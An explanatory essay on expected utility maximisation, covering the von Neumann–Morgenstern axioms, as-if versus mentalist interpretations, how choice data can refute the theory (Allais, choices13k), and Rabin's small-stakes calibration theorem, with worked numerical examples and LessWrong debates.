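# Expected utility maximisation as a model of human and AI decisions: failures of the concept and failures of application

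## Expected utility maximisation and two ways it can fail

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it scores each option's possible outcomes by how much it prefers them, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists use the rule to model consumers and investors, philosophers debate it as an account of rational choice, and some AI safety researchers use it to predict how very capable AI systems would behave. People often make choices that break the rule, and economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether these choices show that the theory is wrong or only that someone has applied it wrongly.

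### Outcomes, lotteries and the sum

An outcome is a result that the agent cares about for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The possible outcomes are that the walker ends up dry with free hands, dry but lugging an umbrella, or wet. Rain is a state of the world, something outside the walker's control that helps determine which outcome each act leads to.

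A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The word covers much more than tickets. On a day with a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry with free hands", and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. The probabilities may be objective chances, like those of a fair coin, or the agent's own degrees of confidence, or the degrees of confidence that the evidence warrants. The arithmetic is the same for all of them. A utility function, finally, assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option *a* is then

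EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

where the sum runs over every outcome *o*, *p*(*o*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses *a*, and *u*(*o*) is its utility.

Suppose an agent can have 50 dollars for certain, or toss a coin that pays 120 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of the toss, which weights the dollar amounts rather than their utilities by probability, is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 0 = 60. This is more than 50, so an agent who cared only about expected value would toss the coin. But if the agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount, the certain 50 dollars has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × √120 + 0.5 × √0, or about 5.48, so this agent should take the 50 dollars.

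The square root does this because it rises more slowly as the amount of money grows. The first 50 dollars add 7.07 to the agent's utility, and the next 70 add only 3.88, so the chance of the larger prize does not make up for the risk of getting nothing. Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic statement of this idea in 1738, using the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but a pauper could not, because the same ducats are worth more to the pauper.

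Economists measure this caution by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given lottery. For the agent with the square root it is 30 dollars, half the expected value of the toss, since √30 is also 5.48. The prize for heads would have to rise to 200 dollars before the agent found the toss as good as the sure 50. A risk-neutral agent, by contrast, is indifferent between a lottery and its expected value paid for certain, and would give up anything below 60 dollars for the original toss. (The example applies the square root to the prize alone. Whether it ought to apply to everything the agent owns is a separate quarrel, and a consequential one.)

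The square root and the plain dollar amount put all sums of money in the same order, since more is better under both, but they lead to opposite choices. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the umbrella example. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and "wet" has a utility of 0, "dry but encumbered" 5 and "dry with free hands" 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better by 4.4 to 4. The zero point and the unit don't affect the choice, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

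### Where the utilities come from

Why should anyone care about a probability-weighted sum, when nobody who tosses the coin for 120 dollars ever receives 60? One old answer is that over a long series of independent, identical gambles, the average gain per gamble will very probably be close to the expected gain of a single one, so maximising expectations works well in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaknesses in this answer. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most. Real trials often affect one another, as when a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. Even over an endless run of gambles, a good average is only overwhelmingly probable, not certain.

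The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took a different route in 1944, one that does without repetition altogether. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for some utility function to fit them. The usual modern statement of their answer has four conditions, the axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. It never simply fails to compare them.
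- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C, at some probability, is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it swamps everything else.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A with some third lottery C to a mixture of B with C in the same proportion. If tails brings C either way, C should make no difference to what the agent wants on heads.

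Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Their result is a representation theorem. The converse also holds, so an agent whose preferences violate even one axiom has no such function.

The dollar example shows how the proof works. The best outcome, 120 dollars, is assigned a utility of 1, and winning nothing is assigned 0. Continuity implies that the agent finds some chance of winning 120 dollars (and otherwise nothing) exactly as good as a sure 50. For the agent with the square-root utility function, that chance is about 65%, so 50 dollars gets a utility of 0.65. Independence implies that if a lottery has 50 dollars as a possible prize, the agent finds it equally good when that prize is replaced with the 65% chance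 of 120. Once every intermediate prize has been replaced in this way, each lottery is reduced to a single overall chance of winning 120 dollars, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. The sure 50 dollars has an expected utility of 0.65 and the coin toss 0.5, so the agent prefers the sure 50, as it did on the square-root scale.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts with an agent's preferences and derives utilities from them. Saying that 50 dollars has a utility of 0.65 therefore only describes which gambles the agent would accept in exchange for it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure or happiness, which could exist before a choice and explain it. An agent's preferences need not be selfish to yield a utility function. Both a miser and someone who would rather give money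 to charity than spend it on lavish dinners have utility functions if their preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his approach, an agent considers rain more likely than snow if it would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

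### A description, a standard and a procedure

People put this one piece of mathematics to three uses, and evidence that damages one of them may leave another untouched.

As a description, the theory is a claim about how agents actually choose. Classical economists often used it this way. Some meant it as an account of the chooser's mental process, while others used it only to predict choices, whatever the process behind them, which is the as-if reading. The descriptive use also extends to AI. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument that we should expect artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can perform cognitive tasks in general to a high level, to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. If people regularly choose in ways that no plausible utility function fits, the description is false of them.

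As a standard, expected utility theory is a claim about how agents ought to choose, so evidence that people choose differently counts against it much less than it counts against the theory as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but adds that this does not settle whether people should decide by expected utility. Similarly, students' mistakes in arithmetic are not evidence against arithmetic. To challenge the standard, a critic needs a case in which an agent breaks an axiom and seems perfectly reasonable in doing so.

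*Expected Utility Maximization* describes the theory as a procedure with three steps: assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action, assign real-numbered utilities to those outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz argues that even if an agent ought to take the best option, it doesn't follow that the agent ought to work out which option that is. On his account, decision theory picks out the option to choose but doesn't tell the agent to calculate first. He adds that if calculating uses time or other resources, the theory seems to imply that an agent should never calculate, since it could take the best option without doing so. This is an odd result for an agent that doesn't yet know which option is best, and it suggests that the standard of choosing the best option gives a limited agent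 little guidance on its own.

*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending the theory, includes a similar caution. It argues that one option is better than another in theory, and leaves particular cases in practice as a further question. It also gives the opinion that people use expected utility maximisation too little. These positions are compatible, because someone can think the standard is correct and the procedure underused without thinking that every choice calls for a calculation.

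### A dispute about where the fault lies

A discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, mixed the three uses. It followed a post urging people to settle the foundations of ethics before a very powerful AI arrives, and part of it was about whether a programmer could give such a system fixed moral rules. One participant said that human brains are equipped to understand flat prohibitions and commands but have no specific machinery for understanding expected utility maximisation. Another asked where this machinery was supposed to be, and why anyone should expect the algorithm to represent our best outcome.

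The speaker answered that they knew of "no-one" who acts as though maximising their expected utility. The speaker also doubted that people really understand the idea. In the speaker's view, we grasp it only by hacking together neural processes that exist for other purposes, so that they produce the words "expected utility maximisation" and the thought of acting to get the most of what one really wants. Yet the speaker held that expected utility maximisation is "by definition" what represents our best outcome, so any shortfall lies in our ability to grasp and apply the concept, never in the concept itself.

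One participant questioned the weak point in the appeal to definition. Suppose we define an algorithm as representing our best outcome and make it the standard of rationality. If its predictions differ a good deal from what people decide, is the algorithm at fault, or the human mind? The same participant noted the opposite danger, that if an algorithm represented a mind perfectly, that mind would count as rational whatever it did. Another participant rejected the appeal to definition outright, arguing that the theory rests on axioms that can fail in strange contexts and that assume a certain framework, for instance that one can enumerate the possibilities. Challenged to name an exception, this participant picked completeness and saw no point in requiring an agent to compare events it will never choose between.

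Much of the disagreement eases once we distinguish expected utility maximisation as a description, a standard and a procedure. The claim that nobody acts as though maximising expected utility concerns the description, and seriously undermines it if true. The claim that expected utility maximisation represents our best outcome concerns the standard. The remark about neural processes and words concerns our grasp of the theory, and bears most directly on whether anyone could carry out the procedure. A person can hold all three views without contradiction. The phrase "by definition" remains doubtful, because von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility from preferences that satisfy the axioms, and whether maximum utility in this sense is anyone's best outcome needs a separate argument.

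A discrepancy between expected utility theory and an agent's conduct can be a failure of application or a failure of the concept. It is a failure of application if it disappears once someone corrects the modeller's description, or the agent's calculation, understanding or execution. If it remains after those corrections, it is a failure of the concept, and the theory is false as a description or wrong as a standard.

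Two different parties can misapply the theory. The modeller, such as an economist with a data set or an engineer trying to predict an AI system, uses the theory to describe an agent. The modeller may choose the wrong utility function. An economist who assumes that everyone is risk-neutral will wrongly predict that the agent tosses the coin for 120 dollars instead of taking the 50. Using the square root of the dollar amount as the utility gives the correct prediction. The modeller may also define the outcomes badly. If the only outcomes are "wet" and "dry", a walker who leaves the umbrella at home seems to choose badly, because taking it guarantees the better result. If the outcomes also include the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, the walker is maximising expected utility under the second set of utilities above.

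The agent, who makes the decision, can make a different kind of error from the modeller. Suppose the agent with the square-root utility function tries to maximise expected utility but mistakenly averages the dollars before taking the root. It compares the root of 60, which is 7.75, with the root of 50, which is 7.07, and tosses the coin. The modeller has described the agent's preferences correctly, but the agent has miscalculated and will take the 50 dollars if someone shows it the mistake. The agent could also misunderstand what the probabilities mean, or reach the right answer and press the wrong button.

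No assignment of utilities fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than *u*(B), *u*(B) greater than *u*(C), and *u*(C) greater than *u*(A). A modeller might still suspect that the options are misdescribed, and that perhaps the A offered against B differs in some respect from the A offered against C. This redescription needs support other than the choices it is meant to explain, since otherwise no behaviour could count against the theory. If the options are described correctly, the agent has made no mistake, and the cycle persists, then the theory is false as a description of this agent.

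Whether expected utility maximisation is also wrong as a standard depends on what the agent would do with its cyclic preferences once it understood the axiom and its own choices. If it would give them up, the violation was a mistake and the standard still holds. The case is harder if it would keep them. Defenders of the axioms will call the agent unreasonable, and critics will ask them to justify that judgement.

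## What it means to act as if maximising expected utility

On the as-if reading, expected utility theory describes an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic statement of this view in a 1948 paper on gambling and insurance. As Starmer recounts in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology* (2004), they expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that their hypothesis was only that people choose as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. In their view, the only relevant test was whether the hypothesis predicted the decisions in question accurately enough, so it didn't matter whether people said they calculated or whether psychologists could find any sign of it.

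Friedman and Savage proposed a utility function that flattens over some ranges of wealth and steepens over others, to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Both usually cost more than their expected payout, but buying insurance suggests a function that flattens as wealth rises, while buying a lottery ticket suggests one that steepens.

### The billiard player

Friedman's best-known illustration, which he repeated in a 1953 essay on the methods of economics, is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle by eye and does the calculations almost instantly, though no player does this. We trust the prediction because an expert must be able to reach much the same result by some other means. Friedman made a similar point about the leaves on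 a tree, which don't deliberate but grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as it could get, because leaves grow better in the sun.

The result comes from practice in the player's case and growth in the tree's, rather than from calculation. It is harder to say what would lead ordinary people to choose under risk as if they were maximising expected utility. Friedman argued that firms that stray far from maximising profit lose money and eventually close. Starmer finds a similar argument for individuals possible but weak, since nobody has shown that markets generally push people towards expected utility maximisation in particular. He does cite evidence that markets can reduce some inconsistencies. People typically demand much more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and this gap tends to shrink in certain repeated auctions. But people get few chances to repeat decisions such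 as choosing a career or a pension.

In 1952 Friedman and Savage took a different approach, arguing that the axioms are so appealing that most readers would never deliberately violate them, which is some reason to think that people do avoid flagrant violations. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle without following it, so the argument also needs the premise that people rarely break principles they accept. A theory of how minds turn principles into choices might support this premise, but the as-if reading sets mental processes aside. Everyday observation doesn't help much either, because the axioms are about consistency between choices. To test transitivity, an observer must see the same person choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

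### Utilities as states of mind

Many philosophers think the as-if reading concedes too much. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that the utilities and probabilities in economic models represent mental states as real as electrons. They use the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. We explain this by saying that he wants coffee and believes there is coffee at Starbucks but none in the office. Mentalism holds that this want and belief are real features of Franz that account for his walk. Behaviourism instead treats them as a convenient summary of what he does.

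Dietrich and List argue mainly against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, choices could be our main evidence about preferences without being all we mean by the word. Dietrich and List also deny that economists must describe behaviour as the maximisation of something. Whether maximisation gives the best explanation is an empirical question, just as it was with whether space obeys Euclid's geometry.

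Anyone who takes utilities to be real has to say which features of the numbers are real, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary. *Realism and representations in decision theory* addresses this problem with an account of when two representations are just different ways of stating the same thing. Other papers object to the mental-state reading as a whole. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* criticises Dietrich and List, arguing that if we identify mental states by the role they play, claims about them collapse into claims about how a person would respond to various inputs, which makes the contrast with behaviourism much less sharp. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should define the preferences in their models by behaviour.

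Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mental-state reading when the theory describes how agents decide, but thinks we cannot do without the behaviourist reading when it sets a standard for how they should decide. If utility is an independent mental quantity, such as strength of desire, rather than something derived from preferences among lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't show that anyone should maximise its expectation. This is a good reason to hesitate before using mental quantities in the standard.

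The choice of reading also affects what counts as a mistake. The agent described earlier has a utility for money equal to the square root of the amount, but wrongly averages the dollars before taking the root. Because a larger average always has a larger root, this agent ranks every lottery by its expected value, exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. On the as-if reading it is therefore risk-neutral and has made no error, but on the mental-state reading it has miscalculated with its own utilities, which is a failure of application. No record of its choices, however long, can show whether it miscalculated. That would take other evidence, such as the agent's account of how it decides, or whether it changes its mind when shown the sum.

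### A utility function for anything

If any function that matches an agent's behaviour counts as its utility function, then every agent has one, however it behaves. A function that assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else will always match, because the agent then always takes the option with the highest utility.

A modeller can fit a utility function even to a rock on a hillside. Lying still has a utility of 1 and leaping into the air has 0, so the rock maximises utility by lying still. If a hiker kicks the rock and it rolls away, the modeller assigns a utility of 1 to rolling after a kick. No movement of the rock could count against its utility function, because the modeller fills in the numbers after seeing what the rock does. Friedman's hypothesis about leaves, by contrast, could have turned out false, because it implies that leaves will generally be denser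 on the south side of a tree, and less so if the tree stands on the northern slope of a hill.

A modeller can remove an inconsistency in someone's choices by describing the outcomes more finely. Suppose Ana takes an apple over a banana, a banana over cherries, and cherries over an apple. No assignment of utilities to the three fruits fits these choices. But utilities can fit them if the modeller treats an apple when a banana was on offer as a different outcome from an apple when cherries were on offer.

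| Ana's choice | What she takes (utility 1) | What she refuses (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or banana | Apple when a banana was on offer | Banana when an apple was on offer |
| Banana or cherries | Banana when cherries were on offer | Cherries when a banana was on offer |
| Cherries or apple | Cherries when an apple was on offer | Apple when cherries were on offer |

There are now six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one choice, so the cycle is gone. But completeness now requires Ana to compare having an apple when a banana was on offer with having cherries when a banana was on offer. Nobody can offer her that choice directly, because a choice between an apple and cherries doesn't include a banana. An economist who defines preference by choice therefore cannot find out which she prefers.

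In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome limits such redescriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and Maurice's preferences do not form a cycle. Ana would need a reason of this kind. If the presence of a banana makes no difference to what is good about an apple, her preferences violate transitivity.

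Broome's principle also rules out some redescriptions that would reconcile the theory with experimental results. Starmer reports a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group heard that the first programme would save 200 people, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group heard that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% preferred it to the same gamble. A modeller could fit both results by treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but the principle forbids this because they are the same outcome and the wording gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

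The principle has its own drawback, because someone must judge which differences make a preference rational. Modellers can't settle this from behaviour alone, and two of them may disagree about it.

Another way to exclude trivial functions is to require that an agent's choices respond to probabilities. As the chance of winning 120 dollars rises, the agent with the square-root utility function should switch from the sure 50 dollars to the gamble at about 65%. An agent that never switched, or switched back at 90%, would not have this utility function. The rock's function assigns utility to the act itself and not to the prizes, so the modeller can't use it to predict any effect of changing the odds.

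A fitted function should also predict choices that the modeller didn't use to fit it. Suppose an agent's earlier choices give 50 dollars a utility of 0.65, on a scale where nothing has 0 and 120 dollars has 1. The agent is then offered either a 50% chance of 50 dollars or a 30% chance of 120. The expected utilities are 0.325 and 0.30, so it should take the chance of 50. If it takes the other option, no utility function over these sums of money fits its preferences. Friedman and Savage's curve should also predict new choices. They shaped it to fit facts about gambling and insurance that they already knew, so those facts alone are weak evidence for it.

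A framework that can represent any agent has some value, because it lets us compare very different agents in the same terms. But an economist who says that consumers maximise some utility function, or an engineer who says the same of future AI systems, hasn't yet predicted anything if any function over any outcomes is allowed.

### True by definition

In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who knew of nobody who acts as though maximising expected utility also said that doing so represents our best outcome "by definition". Taken literally, this confuses options with outcomes. If heads pays 250 dollars, the agent with the square-root function should toss the coin rather than take the sure 50 dollars, but half the time it will get nothing, the worst outcome available. The claim must be that the option with the highest expected utility is the best one to choose.

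We could make this true by defining utility as whatever a person's decisions maximise, and "best" as having the most of it. But then nothing anyone does can count against the claim, and it gives no guidance. Someone who asks which of two job offers has the higher expected utility would find out by choosing, because whichever job she took would have the higher utility by definition. The definition also contradicts the participant's other opinion, because it implies that everyone maximises utility.

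In a milder version of this position, utility measures preference and choice reveals preference. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, grants that an agent can use such a theory to guide its actions "at least to a certain extent". The guidance would have to come from consistency. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C can work out that it shouldn't prefer C to A. But this follows only if preferences ought to be transitive, and a definition of utility doesn't show that they ought to be.

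The alternative is to give "best" a meaning of its own, such as what would make a person's life go well. The claim then has content, and someone can deny it without contradiction. One person might think that two careers are not comparable, and so reject completeness. Another might give special weight to avoiding the worst result, in a way that violates independence. They may be wrong, but showing this takes a separate argument, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof assumes the axioms.

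### What a record of choices can refute

Once a modeller has fixed the outcomes, a record of choices can contradict expected utility theory. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that checking the choices against each axiom in turn can miss the contradiction. Its leading example is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous.

In the version Starmer gives, a person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. For each choice, we can subtract the rejected option's probabilities from the chosen option's.

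| Chosen minus rejected, in percentage points | Nothing | 500,000 dollars | 2.5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | −1 | +11 | −10 |
| Second choice | +1 | −11 | +10 |

Suppose we multiply each difference by the utility of its outcome and add up each row. If a utility function fits, both totals must be positive. But the two rows contain the same numbers with opposite signs, so if one total is positive, the other is negative, and therefore no utility function fits.

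A computer program that checked these two choices against the axioms would still find no violation. Independence links a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of each with a third. Both recorded pairs are mixtures of a pair that the person never saw, 500,000 dollars for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 2.5 million, but neither is a mixture of the other. Whichever of those two lotteries the person preferred, independence would conflict with one of the recorded choices. But the record contains no choice between them, so the program cannot apply the axiom. The axioms guarantee a utility function when they hold for an agent's preferences over all lotteries, but an experimenter sees only a few of those preferences.

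Lim and Strzalecki therefore recommend testing for a utility function directly, using a result that Peter Fishburn published in 1975. A utility function fits the record exactly when no weighted average of the choices' rows of differences is zero in every column. In the Allais example, equal weights make the two rows cancel. A computer can check this condition quickly, even for long records, using a standard method called linear programming. Lim and Strzalecki also strengthen the independence axiom so that it catches every violation, but checking their axiom by brute force means going through every ordering of the choices and of the lotteries within them, which is about 3.7 billion orderings for ten choices.

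The test depends on reading each choice as a strict preference. If people might have been indifferent every time, a function that gives all outcomes the same utility fits any record of choices.

Even a correct test is useless if researchers ask the wrong questions. Some researchers draw their lotteries at random so that they can't select questions that favour one theory. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous range, the choices will fit some utility function with probability one, no matter what people choose. The reason is much the same as for Ana's six outcomes. New questions keep bringing in new prizes, and the modeller can give each one whatever utility fits the choice.

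They confirmed this with choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries. They found no violations of expected utility theory among the 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions, because none of these people had faced questions on which a violation was possible. If we require utility to rise with money, 2,035 people faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them committed one. If we also require each extra dollar to add no more utility than the last, 4,335 people faced such questions, and 1,791 of them committed a violation.

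These violations count against the combination of the theory and the added requirement, and the first requirement is more plausible than the second. Hardly anyone wants less money, so it is hard to blame the 414 violations on the first requirement. But Friedman and Savage's gamblers would violate the second while still maximising expected utility.

Randomness in people's answers causes a different problem. Suppose people choose between an 80% chance of 4 dollars and 3 dollars for certain, and then between a 20% chance of 4 dollars and a 25% chance of 3. If utility equals the amount of money, the 4-dollar lottery has the higher expected utility in both cases, by 0.20 and then by 0.05. Random slips will lead people to choose the 3-dollar option more often when the difference is smaller, so the share who choose the 4-dollar lottery may differ between the two questions even if everyone's underlying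 preferences fit the theory.

Lim and Strzalecki remove this problem by replacing the 80% lottery with a 20% chance of 4 dollars, a 75% chance of 3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Its advantage over the certain 3 dollars is 0.05, the same as in the other question, and the two advantages stay equal whatever utilities we give the prizes. Slips of the same kind should then affect both questions equally. If the shares still differ in a large enough sample, expected utility plus such slips can't explain the difference. If the shares match, the result is consistent with expected utility, but it may also be consistent with some rival theories, because people who don't maximise expected utility can happen to answer these two questions in the same way.

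## Small bets and the question of what utility is measured over

A modeller who applies expected utility theory to money has to decide whether an outcome is the sum that a bet pays or everything the agent owns after the bet. The choice makes a large difference in the coin toss for 120 dollars. When we applied the square root to the prize alone, the agent found the toss exactly as good as a sure 30 dollars. If the agent owns 15,000 dollars and we apply the square root to its total wealth, the certainty equivalent is about 59.94 dollars, six cents below the expected value, and the agent prefers the toss to the sure 50 dollars.

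Economists have usually measured utility over total wealth. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so an agent with a curved utility function of wealth is almost risk-neutral when little is at stake. For example, the agent with square-root utility accepts a 50-50 bet to lose 10 dollars or gain 11 as long as it owns more than about 55 dollars. Real people are much warier of small bets. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes an experiment in which Barberis and colleagues (2006) offered clients of a bank's private wealth division a 50-50 bet to win 550 dollars or lose 500. The clients' median wealth was above 10 million dollars, and 71% of them turned the bet down.

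Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that fitting such refusals with a more sharply curved utility function leads to absurd predictions about larger bets.

### Rabin's calibration result

Suppose an agent refuses the bet to lose 10 dollars or gain 11 at every level of wealth *w*. Its refusal means that the 11 dollars would add no more utility than losing the 10 would take away:

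*u*(*w* + 11) − *u*(*w*) ≤ *u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 10)

Suppose also that marginal utility, the utility of one extra dollar, never rises as the agent gets richer. Each of the 11 dollars above *w* is then worth at least as much as an extra dollar at *w* + 11, and each of the 10 dollars below *w* is worth at most as much as an extra dollar at *w* − 10. So 11 times the marginal utility at *w* + 11 cannot exceed 10 times the marginal utility at *w* − 10. These wealth levels are 21 dollars apart, so the agent values an extra dollar at most 10/11 as much at the higher level as at the lower one.

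The agent would still refuse the bet if it were 21 dollars richer, so we can repeat the step. After 42 dollars the fraction is at most (10/11)², or about 0.83. After 2,100 dollars it is below one ten-thousandth.

Let one unit of utility be the value of an extra dollar at the agent's present wealth. The first 21 dollars that it gains are worth at most 21 units, the next 21 at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. This series never adds up to more than 21 × 11 = 231 units, so even a billion dollars is worth no more than that. Losing 21 dollars lowers utility by at least 21 units, losing the next 21 lowers it by at least a further 21 × 11/10, and losing eight such blocks, 168 dollars in all, lowers it by at least 240. The agent must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet that risks 168 dollars, however large the possible gain.

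Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, tighten this by comparing blocks of 11 dollars. The 10 dollars just below the agent's wealth are worth at most 10/11 of the 11 dollars just below it, because the eleventh is worth no less than the others. Together with the refusal, this implies that each block of 11 dollars is worth at most 10/11 of the block beneath it. The factor now applies every 11 dollars instead of every 21, and the loss that no gain can outweigh drops to 88 dollars. They also recalculated Rabin's tables. Some of their results for agents that refuse a slightly larger bet at every level of wealth are:

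| Possible loss in a 50-50 bet | Gains refused by an agent that refuses "lose 100, gain 105" | Gains refused by an agent that refuses "lose 100, gain 110" |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars | up to 483 dollars | up to 601 dollars |
| 800 dollars | up to 1,280 dollars | up to 6,716 dollars |
| 1,000 dollars | up to 1,918 dollars | any gain |
| 2,000 dollars | any gain | any gain |

The problem remains even if the agent refuses the small bet only up to a certain level of wealth. Balter and colleagues calculate that if an agent has 290,000 dollars and would refuse "lose 100, gain 110" at any wealth up to 300,000, it must also refuse to risk 1,000 dollars for 2.4 million.

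However, the premise requires people to refuse small bets over a wide range of wealth, and the bank experiment tested each client at only one level. If the clients would have refused at every level, the theory implies that they would not risk 4,400 dollars, however large the possible gain. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) note in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that Rabin relied on readers to recognise that they would refuse such bets themselves. They also cite experiments by Cox and colleagues (2013) in which no concave utility function (one in which marginal utility falls as wealth rises) fitted people's choices over small and large bets.

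### Neville and his critics

*Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a post on LessWrong, applies Rabin's argument to an imaginary man called Neville, who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose 50 dollars or gain 55 whenever he has less than about 20,000 dollars. The ratio is again 10 to 11, so each additional 105 dollars reduces his marginal utility to at most 10/11 of its previous level. Suppose he has 15,000 dollars, and one unit of utility is the value to him of one more dollar at that wealth. Losing 1,500 dollars lowers his utility by at least 2,937 units. Gaining 5,040 dollars raises it by at most 1,143, and each dollar after that adds less than 0.012. To make up the difference, he would need about 149,000 dollars on top of the 5,040. Neville must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 1,500 dollars or gain 150,000.

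The post concludes that expected utility maximisation is an excellent standard but "completely wrong as a descriptive theory of how humans behave". One commenter replied that the post had misapplied the theory, and that the example shows only that people are maximising something other than their future wealth. They may use small bets to signal how they would behave when more is at stake, or care about how often they win.

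Another participant objected that economists who explain caution over small bets say that people's utility functions are concave in money, and don't offer "a two billion line utility function". Rabin's argument is aimed at the explanation from concavity. The first commenter's defence also predicts nothing until someone says what else people care about.

A commenter in a later LessWrong thread, *Rabin's paradox*, made the more definite suggestion that a student who needs 300 dollars to get through the month may suffer more from losing 100 than she would benefit from gaining 110. If someone offers her the same kind of bet for much larger sums, it makes sense to find a loan and accept. This is a valid utility function, though a more complicated one. It predicts that people with plenty of spare cash will accept small favourable bets, but most of the private bank's clients refused one.

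Others doubted that Neville's refusal has anything to do with utility. A stranger who offers a bet on good terms may know something about the coin. One participant expected to refuse such a bet for this reason, but would happily take it if a public random-number website decided the result. If that explains the refusal, the modeller has used the wrong probabilities, which is a failure of application. A commenter also questioned whether the large refusals are as absurd as the post assumes, citing a 2005 paper by Shane Frederick in which, as the commenter remembered it, a fairly large fraction of people preferred 500 dollars for certain to a 15% chance of a million. The reply was that plenty of people would still refuse Neville's small bet and accept the large one, and that they are enough to be a problem for the theory.

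### Utility of wealth and utility of income

Rabin's derivation can combine refusals at different levels of wealth only because it assumes that utility depends on final wealth alone, so that all the refusals constrain the same curve. If we instead measure utility over gains and losses from current wealth, refusing the bet gives the same inequality at every level of wealth, *u*(11) + *u*(−10) ≤ 2*u*(0). That inequality implies nothing about a bet that risks losing 1,500 dollars.

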